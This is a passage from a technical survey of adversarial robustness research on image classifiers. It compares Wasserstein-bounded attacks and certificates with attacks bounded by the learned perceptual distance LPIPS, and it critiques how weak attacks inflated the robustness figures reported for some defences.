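Post-processing clearly failed on one classifier, the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained against projected Sinkhorn. Before the correction, Frank-Wolfe lowered its accuracy to 0.8% at ε = 0.1 and 0.0% at ε = 0.5. After the correction, accuracy rose with the radius, from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, because a larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. A larger radius probably lets the attack concentrate more mass in a few pixels,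 so the correction undoes more of the attack. Evaluators can limit this error by also counting successes found at smaller radii, which would keep accuracy at or below 4.8% at all the larger radii. PGD with the dual projection was much less affected, with accuracy of 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 0.6% at ε = 0.5 after correction.

The correction can also strengthen the attack as a side effect. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against Frank-Wolfe attacks, the correction lowered accuracy under Frank-Wolfe from 63.9% to 62.6% at ε = 0.005.

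Wu, Wang and Yu had no efficient algorithm for correcting the images from projected Sinkhorn, so in these comparisons they let that attack exceed the pixel limit. This gave it an advantage over their own post-processed attacks. Even so, it left the standard MNIST classifier with 96.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 in the setting that Wong and colleagues had used. Hu and colleagues measured a 4% increase in radius when they added the cap, so enforcing the limit would probably have made the attack slightly weaker.

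## How far weak attacks inflated reported Wasserstein robustness

In 2019, Wong and colleagues reported that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network much harder to fool with Wasserstein attacks. At a radius of 0.1, their attack lowered a standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, but it lowered the accuracy of a network trained against it only from 80.7% to 76%. A stronger attack published in 2020 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy to at most 20%, and probably close to zero, at about the same radius.

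### The 2019 test and its warning signs

The 2019 test increased the radius during each attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD started with a ball of radius 0.001 and enlarged it by 17% every ten steps until the network misclassified the image or 400 steps had passed. On MNIST, the radius started at 0.3 and grew by 10% every ten steps, for up to 200 steps. The accuracy at radius ε is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when the ball reaches ε. One run per image gives the accuracy at every radius, and this accuracy can never rise as the radius grows.

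The drawback is that the attack takes only ten steps at each radius, although it keeps its progress from the smaller balls and has taken about 300 steps by the time the CIFAR-10 radius nears 0.1. When Wu, Wang and Yu later ran projected Sinkhorn at separate radii, the standard MNIST network kept 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with about 50% in the 2019 test. The growing radius may therefore have weakened the attack somewhat, but much less than its other weaknesses did.

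The attack used in training was even weaker. It had 50 steps, and on CIFAR-10 its radius grew from 0.01 to at most 0.38. Training used the first misclassified image the attack found. Wong and colleagues chose this scheme because a network trained at a single radius may fail against a slightly larger one, and a large fixed radius may produce training images that no network could classify.

Results in their appendix suggested that the attack was too weak. When they varied the entropy weight γ on MNIST, the attack needed a larger radius at larger γ. With γ at 0.1 or above, and in almost all cases at 0.01, the projection blurred the image so badly that the attack never succeeded. The smallest value they tested was 0.001, which they also used in the main MNIST experiments. A network's robustness does not depend on γ, so the trend gave reason to suspect that the attack would find smaller perturbations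 with an even smaller γ.

They also varied the window within which mass could move. Windows of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels gave similar results, while 3 × 3 windows sometimes weakened the attack. So the 5 × 5 window was probably not the main problem, although a stronger attack might have made better use of a larger one.

### Larger steps in a better direction

Hu and colleagues attacked the same trained networks again, with much larger steps and using the L2 direction instead of the sign of the gradient. The table shows accuracy in percent as they added each change. The radii are multiplied by a pixel count, as in their paper.

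| Network and attack | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps | 80 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, larger steps in L2 direction | 68 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| MNIST, original attack | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
| MNIST, larger steps | 96 | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST, larger steps in L2 direction | 90 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

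The MNIST entries of 100% can't be ordinary accuracies, because the network gets only about 97% of unaltered images right. Perhaps the search started at a larger radius in these cases, so no image could count as misclassified below it.

On CIFAR-10, a listed radius of 100 could correspond to anything from 0.011 to 0.098 on the 2019 paper's scale, but two comparisons favour the low end. First, under the original attack, the trained network keeps 77% accuracy at a listed radius of 1,000, and the 2019 paper reports 76% at 0.1. The low-end conversion puts 1,000 at 0.11. Other conversions put it at 0.33 or 0.98, which would mean that accuracy stayed level or rose while the radius grew at least threefold. Second, Wu, Wang and Yu's attacks leave the same network with about 42% accuracy at ε = 0.005, and Hu and colleagues' attack leaves it with 35% at a listed radius of 50, which is 0.0054 under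 the low-end conversion. The 76% reported in 2019 falls to about 0% if the low-end conversion is right, or to 20% if the high-end one is.

How much step size and direction each matter depends on the radius. At a listed radius of 500, larger steps alone lower CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80% to 1%, leaving almost nothing for a better direction to improve. At 100, larger steps account for 27 points of the drop and the L2 direction for another 35. On MNIST at a radius of 100, they account for 6 and 49 points. These shares depend on changing the step size first, since Hu and colleagues did not try the L2 direction with small steps.

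The L2 direction probably does better because the sign discards information about where moving mass raises the loss most. Longer steps do not explain the advantage, since Hu and colleagues matched the largest change to any pixel, so most pixels change less than they would in a sign step. Suppose the gradient is 1 and −1 at one pair of neighbouring pixels, and 0.01 and −0.01 at another pair. With a budget of 0.1, moving mass only within the first pair raises the linearized loss by 0.2. A sign step treats both pairs alike, and splitting the budget evenly between them raises the linearized loss by only 0.101. A real image has hundreds of such pairs, so the shortfall can be much larger. When the radius is large enough, the attack can succeed despite this waste, which fits the pattern in the table.

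### Better projection on standard networks

Wu, Wang and Yu compared attacks on networks without adversarial training. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks came from Wong and colleagues, and the ImageNet network was a standard ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent. Images from the dual projection and Frank-Wolfe attacks are corrected to the valid pixel range, while those from projected Sinkhorn are not.

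| Attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 | ImageNet, 0.001 | ImageNet, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, larger γ | 96.5 | 78.0 | 40.1 | 93.0 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 52.4 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smaller γ | 95.2 | 58.2 | failed | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| PGD with dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

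On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger γ is the value used in 2019. The smaller is the lowest Wu, Wang and Yu could use before numerical problems stopped the attack, and on MNIST the attack already failed at the two largest radii with this value. Reducing γ from 1/3000 to 1/10,000 with the step size unchanged lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 0.005 by 20 points, which is direct evidence that the entropy term had been weakening the attack.

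The original attack missed much of the Wasserstein ball. In the 2019 test, it needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. PGD with the dual projection reduces accuracy to 3.4% at 0.005, a twentieth of that radius.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret. Wu, Wang and Yu used the first 100 validation images, of which the network classified 72 correctly without an attack. But figures such as 38.1% and 52.4% cannot come from 100 images. All ten projected Sinkhorn results on ImageNet would fit a sample of 147, so the attacks may not have been run on the same images. Even so, the 31-point gap at ε = 0.005 is far too large to be sampling error.

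The comparison also changed the step direction on all three datasets. PGD followed the sign of the gradient with projected Sinkhorn, as in 2019, but the gradient itself with the dual projection. The drop from 65.6% to 3.4% therefore reflects both an accurate projection and a better step direction, and Hu and colleagues' ablation suggests that direction alone can account for tens of points.

The entropy term also largely explains the outlines that Wong and colleagues saw in their perturbations, but step size matters too. Wu, Wang and Yu used 1,000 small steps to reproduce clear outlines with projected Sinkhorn, which let the approximation error build up. With the usual step size of 0.1, the perturbations were often just blurry, though still much denser than those from the newer attacks.

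### Poor steps or poor projection?

Hu and colleagues attributed the weakness of the 2019 attack to its steps, while Wu, Wang and Yu attributed it to the projection. The explanations overlap, because large steps hide part of the projection error. Wu, Wang and Yu thought this was probably why large steps strengthened projected Sinkhorn in their experiments.

If large steps hid all of the error, the two groups' attacks would be about equally strong. They are on the standard MNIST network, where both need a radius of about 0.13 for a typical digit. They are also roughly equal on the trained CIFAR-10 network if the low-end conversion is right. But on the MNIST network trained in 2019, Hu and colleagues' attack leaves 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.128, while PGD with the dual projection leaves 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1.

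That network was trained on images made with the entropic projection, which Hu and colleagues kept in their stronger attack. This training may still have protected it against their attack, but not against one with a different projection. Better steps may therefore be enough to test networks that were not trained against projected Sinkhorn, but testing a network that was seems to require another solver. A cleaner test would run both projections with the same steps on the same networks, which neither paper reports.

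Wong and colleagues also found in 2019 that the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with certified robustness to small L∞ changes fell only from 66% to 61% under their attack at ε = 0.1. They concluded that L∞ robustness transfers well to the Wasserstein ball. Neither group retested this network, and 61% accuracy under such a weak attack is little evidence of its robustness.

### What stronger attacks add to training

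A better attack can improve both training images and measurements. Wu, Wang and Yu trained an MNIST network with 40 Frank-Wolfe steps at ε = 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 network with at most 30 steps at ε = 0.005. The table compares these networks, in percent, with standard networks and with those trained in 2019, using a radius of 0.5 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | PGD with dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
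|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.9 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, trained in 2019 | 97.3 | 86.5 | 0.6 | 39.6 |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 90.5 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8 | 85.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained in 2019 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6 | 81.8 | 56.8 | 62.6 |

Training with Frank-Wolfe raised the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks from 0.6% to 59.7% on MNIST and from 41.2% to 56.8% on CIFAR-10. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10. The 2019 MNIST network's 39.6% accuracy under the Frank-Wolfe attack is misleadingly high because the pixel-range correction undid many successful attacks.

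The 2019 training helped on CIFAR-10, where its network keeps far higher accuracy than the standard one at ε = 0.005, but it did harm on MNIST. There, PGD with the dual projection at ε = 0.1 reduces the standard network's accuracy to 63.4% and the trained network's to 1.1%. Wu, Wang and Yu suspect that the trained network overfitted to projected Sinkhorn. Its accuracy under projected Sinkhorn with γ = 1/1500 is also suspicious, because it rises with the radius, from 82.7% at ε = 0.3 to 90.5% at ε = 0.5.

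Hu and colleagues also retrained networks with their own attack. At a listed radius of 100, the new MNIST network kept 81% accuracy, compared with 39% for the 2019 network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52% and 20%. But the new networks did worse than the old ones under the original attack at large radii. Hu and colleagues suggest that the 2019 networks had overfitted to the weak attack, much as networks trained on single-step L∞ attacks sometimes resist only those attacks.

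The new CIFAR-10 network may have a similar problem. Its accuracy falls to 43% at a listed radius of 200 and stays within one point of that up to 1,600, at every step size from 0.04 to 0.08. A ball with eight times the radius should contain many more damaging images, and the same method brings the 2019 network down to 0% by 1,000. Either the attack did not search the larger balls well enough, or the network resists this attack without being robust. Either way, the 43% at 1,600 is probably far above the true robust accuracy.

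The two retrained MNIST networks can be compared at a radius of about 0.5. Wu, Wang and Yu's network keeps 59.7% accuracy under attack, and Hu and colleagues' keeps 41% at a listed radius of 400, or 0.51. Each paper used its own attack. The dual projection was the stronger attack on the 2019 MNIST network, so a weaker test seems unlikely to explain Wu, Wang and Yu's better result. But their attempts to train at ε = 0.4 and 0.5 collapsed, so better solvers did not remove every obstacle to training at larger radii.

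Later work has used the stronger attacks for evaluation. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses PGD with the dual projection to test CIFAR-10 networks trained only against Lp attacks. It finds that penalizing variation in a network's internal features within the Lp ball during training also improves accuracy under Wasserstein attack. This is better evidence of transfer from Lp training than the 2019 result, because the attack is much stronger.

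### Certified lower bounds

Even the strongest attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no image within some radius changes the network's answer. Many certificates for Lp balls compute the range of values each pixel can take, then track these ranges through the network. Wong and colleagues explained why this fails for the Wasserstein ball. In a digit of mass 100, emptying one white pixel into its neighbour requires a radius of only 0.01, so at that radius any single stroke pixel with a free neighbour can turn black. The ranges do not reflect that only one such move fits within the radius, so they also allow the whole digit to disappear, which makes the certificate useless.

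Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided this with the first certificate designed for the Wasserstein ball. They represent a change to an image as a flow, the net mass that crosses each border between neighbouring pixels. If distance between pixels is counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest total absolute flow that turns one into the other. An L1 certificate on flows therefore also certifies robustness to Wasserstein changes in the image.

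The certificate uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Here the noise is added to the flows:

1. Draw a random flow, with independent Laplace noise of standard deviation σ at every border between pixels.
2. Apply the flow to the image and classify the result.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and compute a lower bound p on the probability of the winning label, with 95% confidence.

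An attacker who changes the flow by a total of ρ can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of exp(√2·ρ/σ). The winning label's probability can shrink by this factor while that of all the others together grows by it, so the label is safe as long as p/(1 − p) is at least exp(2√2·ρ/σ). Straight-line distances between pixels can be shorter than horizontal and vertical ones by a factor of up to √2, which gives the certified radius on the scale of the attacks above:

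ε = (σ/4)·log(p/(1 − p))

More noise raises the factor σ but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi got the best result at σ = 0.01, where they certified the correct label for half of the test images at a radius of 0.0132 or more. With twice the noise, this median radius fell to 0.0095. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002, where ordinary accuracy was 77.6%. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the formula gives only about 0.020 at σ = 0.01.

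Adding noise directly to the pixels also gives a certificate, but the best MNIST median with this method was only 0.0062. Flow noise does less damage because it moves brightness between neighbouring pixels without changing their sum. Exchanges inside a k × k patch therefore don't affect the patch's total brightness, and the variance of that total grows with the patch's perimeter, 4k, instead of its area, k².

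These radii are tiny. For a digit of mass 100, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving the mass of 1.3 white pixels by one pixel. Levine and Feizi's attack on their own smoothed MNIST network needed a median radius about a hundred times as large as the certified one. But they used projected Sinkhorn, which on the standard MNIST network needed a radius about three times as large as Hu and colleagues' attack did. A stronger attack would probably succeed at a smaller radius and narrow the gap, but it is hard to predict by how much for a smoothed network.

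Comparing different networks gives a similar result. Wu, Wang and Yu's retrained networks still classify more than half of their test images correctly under attack at ε = 0.5 on MNIST and ε = 0.005 on CIFAR-10. These radii are about 38 and 22 times the largest median radii certified for other networks. The retrained networks have no certificates, so a better attack could still lower their accuracy substantially.

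Some of the gap comes from the certificates themselves. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* points out that many flows in the L1 ball would give pixels negative values. A certificate that covers these flows has to rule out errors on impossible images, which can make its radius smaller than necessary. The paper instead merges the map from flows to images with the network's first layer, which is possible because the map is linear apart from a constant. Existing L1 verifiers then apply directly, with no noise or voting. A verifier that also handles linear constraints can exclude the flows that make pixels negative. If it always found the exact answer, the certified radius would be exact for distances counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Excluding those flows takes more computation, because the smaller set is harder to search than an L1 ball.

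Only one flow exists between any two one-dimensional signals of equal mass, so the L1 distance between flows is exactly the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* adapts Wasserstein smoothing to this case and tests its own attack against the smoothed classifiers.

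## Attacks bounded by a learned perceptual distance

The Wasserstein distance is a fixed formula that matches human vision poorly in some cases, such as slight changes in brightness. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead set out to cover all changes to an image that people cannot see. Identifying these changes requires a human viewer, so they substituted a distance computed by a neural network. Their two attacks for this threat model give very different accuracies on the same classifiers.

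### From activations to a distance

The distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the internal activations of an image classifier on two images. Each convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each position. Laidlaw and colleagues compute a distance from these outputs as follows.

1. Run the image through the network and record the outputs of several layers. For AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, they use the first five ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero.
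2. At each grid position, scale the list of channel values to Euclidean length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that large grids don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x).

The distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original LPIPS (Zhang et al., 2018) also scales the channels by weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw et al. omit these weights because the distance tracks human vision well without them.

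With AlexNet, the distance can't exceed √10, or about 3.16. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two channel vectors of length 1 are at most √2 apart, and each of the five layers adds at most 2 to the squared distance. Most of the experiments use a radius of 0.5. If all five layers contribute equally, the channel vectors of an image at that distance are at an angle of roughly 13° to those of the original.

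The allowed set contains every image with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and pixel values between 0 and 1. This set need not be convex. For example, a toy network might have a single feature, the absolute difference between two neighbouring pixels, which detects an edge whichever side is brighter. If we ignore the normalization, the feature is 1 for both the original image (1, 0) and the image (0, 1), so both are allowed at every radius. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has no edge and lies at distance 1, so it is outside the set when ε < 1.

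Projection is difficult here too, because the nearest allowed image may not be unique. With ε = 0.2, the grey image (0.5, 0.5) has two, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). AlexNet combines many such features over several layers, and no formula gives the nearest point of the resulting set. *NCVX* (2022), which describes a general-purpose solver, points out that the ReLU functions also make both the loss and the distance non-differentiable at some points.

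### Which network sets the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded if the classifier being attacked also computes the perceptual distance, and externally bounded if a separate network computes it.

Self-bounded attacks give each classifier a different allowed set, so their results are hard to compare. Distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from a ResNet-50, so the paper pairs a self-bounded radius of 0.25 with an external one of 0.5. Even with this adjustment, a perceptually trained classifier for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, kept at least 39.6% accuracy under self-bounded versions of the stronger attack, compared with 2.4% to 4.2% under external versions. One likely reason is that a self-bounded attack must limit changes to the same activations the classifier uses to choose a label.

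For their main evaluations, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compute every distance with AlexNet. All classifiers then face the same allowed set.

### Perceptual PGD

Like ordinary PGD, Perceptual PGD takes a step that raises the loss and then applies a projection. Both operations need new methods because the step's fixed length is now measured in LPIPS.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let J be the Jacobian of φ, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. A small change δ moves the image a perceptual distance of about ‖Jδ‖₂. The best step of perceptual length η therefore solves

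maximize gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

The solution is

δ = η·v/‖Jv‖₂, where JᵀJ·v = g

This step changes a pixel more when doing so raises the loss a lot for little perceptual distance. Suppose the loss rises equally fast with two pixels, g = (1, 1), but the distance is ten times as sensitive to the first, so J has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. With η = 0.1, the best step is about (0.001, 0.0995), which raises the linearized loss by 0.10. A step of the same perceptual length along g is about (0.01, 0.01) and raises the linearized loss by only 0.02.

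For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has over 22 billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids building it by solving the equation for v using only products of JᵀJ with vectors. To multiply a vector u by J, the attack moves the image slightly along u, measures the change in φ and divides by the size of the move. A backward pass through the network then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Laidlaw and colleagues run five iterations, so v is a rough solution.

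If the step leaves the allowed set, the attack projects the image back with a method based on Newton's. Let u now be the gradient of the distance at the current image x′. Each iteration makes the update

x′ ← x′ − (d(x, x′) − ε + s)·u/‖u‖₂²

where s = 0.01 is a small overshoot. If the distance is 0.80, the radius 0.50 and the slope ‖u‖₂ is 2, the image moves back by 0.31/2 = 0.155 in Euclidean length. On a curved distance the first move may fall short, so the method repeats it until the image is inside, usually after two or three iterations. The image it reaches is allowed but need not be the nearest.

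Laidlaw and colleagues also tried projecting by bisection, which searches for the boundary along the straight line back to the original image. On the perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier, Perceptual PGD left 45.2% accuracy with bisection and 28.7% with the Newton method, so the choice of projection alone accounts for 16.5 points of apparent robustness. Bisection shrinks every part of the change equally, including the parts that raise the loss most, whereas the Newton step follows the direction in which the distance falls fastest.

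The paper's appendix contradicts itself by describing each method as the one used throughout, but the main results are close to the figures for the Newton method. The printed algorithms omit the limits on pixel values. As with the Wasserstein distance, clipping can increase the LPIPS distance, so evaluators should recompute the distance after clipping.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

During the search, the second attack subtracts the penalty λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε) from the margin instead of projecting.

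1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise, with λ = 0.01.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin minus the penalty and scale it to Euclidean length 1. Call this direction Δ.
3. Estimate how fast the distance grows along Δ, by measuring the distance between the current image and one moved 0.1 along Δ, then dividing by 0.1. Call the result m.
4. Move by (η/m)·Δ, which is a perceptual distance of about η. The value of η shrinks from ε to ε/10 over the round.
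5. At the end of the round, multiply λ by 10 if the image is outside the allowed set. Then start another round from the current image.
6. After five rounds, project the image if it is still outside.

Inside the set, the penalty is zero and the attack only raises the margin. Outside, λ determines whether moving further out improves the objective. If moving outwards raises the margin by 3 per unit of distance, the attack keeps moving the image away from the set at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and moves it back towards the set at λ = 10.

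The final projection brings the image within the distance bound but ignores the loss, so it can undo a successful attack. The choice of projection mattered little in the AlexNet-bounded test, where accuracy was 4.2% with bisection and 2.4% with the Newton method. In the self-bounded test, accuracy was 39.6% with bisection and 53.8% with the Newton method. Since the projection changes only images outside the bound, a gap that large suggests that the penalty had left many images outside it.

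### Perceptual adversarial training and its faster attack

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on attacked images from the LPIPS ball. In the self-bounded version, the classifier being trained also computes the distance, so the set of allowed images changes during training. The externally bounded version uses a fixed AlexNet for this.

Laidlaw and colleagues train with Fast-LPA, a shortened Lagrangian attack, because running five rounds for every training image would take too long. Fast-LPA runs a single round of ten steps, raises λ steadily from 1 to 10 and skips the final projection. For self-bounded training, it takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for ordinary PGD.

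Fast-LPA does not guarantee that its final image is within the perceptual bound, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn against using it for evaluation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, measured how often it violates the bound. On a perceptually trained ImageNet-100 classifier at ε = 0.5, 73.8% of its final images exceeded the bound when it maximized cross-entropy, and 41.6% when it maximized the margin. Counting all its successes would make the classifier look too weak, but counting only the valid ones would make it look too strong, because Fast-LPA found valid successes for 3.5% of images with cross-entropy and 56.8% with the margin, while the full Lagrangian attack found them for 80.5% and 97.0%. None of the full attack's images exceeded the bound.

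In training, an image slightly outside the set does little harm because the classifier still learns from a difficult example. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training at a radius of 0.4 without a projection gave results similar to training at 0.5 with one, so skipping the projection works much like using a larger training radius.

### Two attacks on the same classifiers

The table shows Laidlaw and colleagues' results in percent. Every test uses AlexNet to measure perceptual distance and limits attacks to a radius of 0.5. The last two columns give accuracy under each attack.

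| Dataset and training | No attack | Perceptual PGD | Lagrangian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks | 86.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attacks | 85.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, manifold regularization | 72.1 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT | 82.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-bounded PAT | 71.6 | 26.6 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 attacks | 75.3 | 22.0 | 0.5 |
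| ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT | 72.6 | 29.2 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100, AlexNet-bounded PAT | 75.7 | 31.1 | 1.6 |

Measured with Perceptual PGD alone, the L2-trained ImageNet-100 classifier has 22.0% robust accuracy, not far below the perceptually trained classifiers. The stronger Lagrangian attack shows that its true robust accuracy is at most 0.5%. Perceptual training raises accuracy under the Lagrangian attack, but only to 2.4% at best on ImageNet-100.

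On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet-bounded classifier is the most accurate under both Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian attack, partly because its training radius was 1 instead of 0.5. When Laidlaw and colleagues reduced that radius to 0.7, which they considered comparable to the self-bounded setting, its accuracy fell from 26.6% to 17.8% under Perceptual PGD and from 9.8% to 4.9% under the Lagrangian attack. Its accuracy without an attack rose from 71.6% to 80.0%.

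Manifold regularization, which trains a classifier to give stable outputs around each image without generating attacks, is the exception in the table. Perceptual PGD was slightly stronger than the Lagrangian attack here, leaving 8.7% accuracy compared with 9.1%. On the other CIFAR-10 classifiers that kept any accuracy under Perceptual PGD, the Lagrangian attack left well under half as much.

The ranking of the defences depends on the attack. Manifold regularization has lower robust accuracy than self-bounded PAT under Perceptual PGD (8.7% against 13.1%), but much higher robust accuracy under the Lagrangian attack (9.1% against 2.1%). Something about the manifold-regularized classifier probably hinders the Lagrangian search, in which case its true robust accuracy could be much lower than either figure. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail would give an upper bound of at most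 8.7%, and possibly much less if the attacks succeed on different images.

It is less clear why the Lagrangian attack is usually stronger, because Perceptual PGD chooses its steps more carefully. However, Perceptual PGD's projection after each step doesn't take the loss into account, while the Lagrangian attack's penalty lets it leave the set and return by a route that keeps the margin high. The Lagrangian attack also takes more steps, 200 compared with 40 if the paper's setting of 40 applies to each round. Even so, with three Newton iterations per projection, the paper's formulas give roughly 1,000 network passes per image for either attack.

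The Lagrangian attack also did better in the rerun by Liang and colleagues, with 97.0% valid successes to Perceptual PGD's 38.5% when both maximized the margin. Perceptual PGD's rate is well below what the original paper's accuracies imply, which suggests that the attack's strength depends heavily on settings. Both attacks were weaker with cross-entropy. With each loss, a general-purpose constrained solver found more valid successes than either attack.

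*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness to several kinds of attack, later adopted both perceptual attacks. It runs attacks in the LPIPS ball for 40 iterations, twice as many as the others.

### How visible a distance of 0.5 is

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the distance on crowdworkers. Each participant saw an original image and an attacked version in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen between them for a quarter of a second. Participants then said whether the images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, which came from seven attacks at three radii each. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

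The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated with its average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet (r = 0.94). AlexNet predicted these answers better than the other networks tested, and even an untrained network predicted them better than L2. But the correlation compares averages over groups of images, so it gives little evidence of how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of a single attacked image.

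The same data show that equal LPIPS radii don't guarantee equal visibility. At ε = 0.5, participants noticed 27% of the changes made by the Lagrangian attack but only 9% of those made by Perceptual PGD, which needed a radius of 1 to reach 25%. At these similarly visible settings, the AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 classifier had 1.6% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack and 8.2% under Perceptual PGD. The accuracy gap is therefore about 7 points at similar visibility, compared with 30 at equal radii.

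The Lagrangian attack's successes are still valid, because its images are in the allowed set. But the attack may be finding images whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. Perceptual PGD might also be stopping well inside the ball. In either case, people notice the changes 27% of the time, so "imperceptible" overstates how hard they are to see. The study used only ImageNet-100 images, so the visibility of a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

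### The distance can be fooled too

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and small changes to an image can cause errors in it, as they can in classifiers. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on a dataset in which people had chosen which of two distorted images looks more like a reference. They kept 12,227 cases where everyone agreed, then attacked the preferred image to increase its measured distance from the reference. Changes that people would hardly notice could reverse the ranking of the two images under every metric they studied, including LPIPS. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues had built a threat model on LPIPS before anyone had established that LPIPS was robust.

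If an invisible change raises the LPIPS distance above ε, the allowed set is too small. It excludes an image it was meant to include, and a classifier can pass the test while remaining vulnerable to that image. The opposite error, a visible change with a small distance, makes the set too large. With either error, accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy over the LPIPS ball, but the ball is a worse approximation of the set of invisible changes.

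Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that maximize the LPIPS distance. On nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images, the distance rose above 0.5, which they treat as the threshold of visibility. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is almost 13 on the scale from 0 to 255. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, participants noticed 39% of the L∞ attacks at 8 on that scale. The *R-LPIPS* experiment shows that LPIPS is easy to inflate, but it is weaker evidence that invisible changes are enough to inflate it.

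### Metrics designed to resist attack

An early remedy, E-LPIPS (2019), averages the distance over many random transformations of the images. R-LPIPS instead relearns the channel weights of LPIPS through adversarial training that attacks one of the images being compared. This improves robustness moderately. On distortions produced by neural networks, an L∞ attack of radius 8/255 lowered agreement with human choices from 83.5% to 70.0% for LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS.

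Ghazanfari and colleagues then repeated the perceptual attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, using R-LPIPS as the bound and keeping the radius at 0.5. The accuracy of AlexNet-bounded PAT fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under Perceptual PGD, and from 9.8% to 0.2% under the Lagrangian attack. They conclude that stronger attacks easily break the defence.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because a radius of 0.5 does not mean the same thing under both metrics. R-LPIPS assigns much smaller distances to small changes, so its ball of radius 0.5 may also contain far larger changes. For example, if every LPIPS distance were halved, the ball of radius 0.5 would contain the same images as the original ball of radius 1. On ImageNet-100, increasing the LPIPS radius from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy under Perceptual PGD from 31.4% to 8.2%. A fair test would first match the radii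 by how visible the changes are, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their attacks. The paper shows examples in which the changes are hard to see, but these do not replace a study of visibility.

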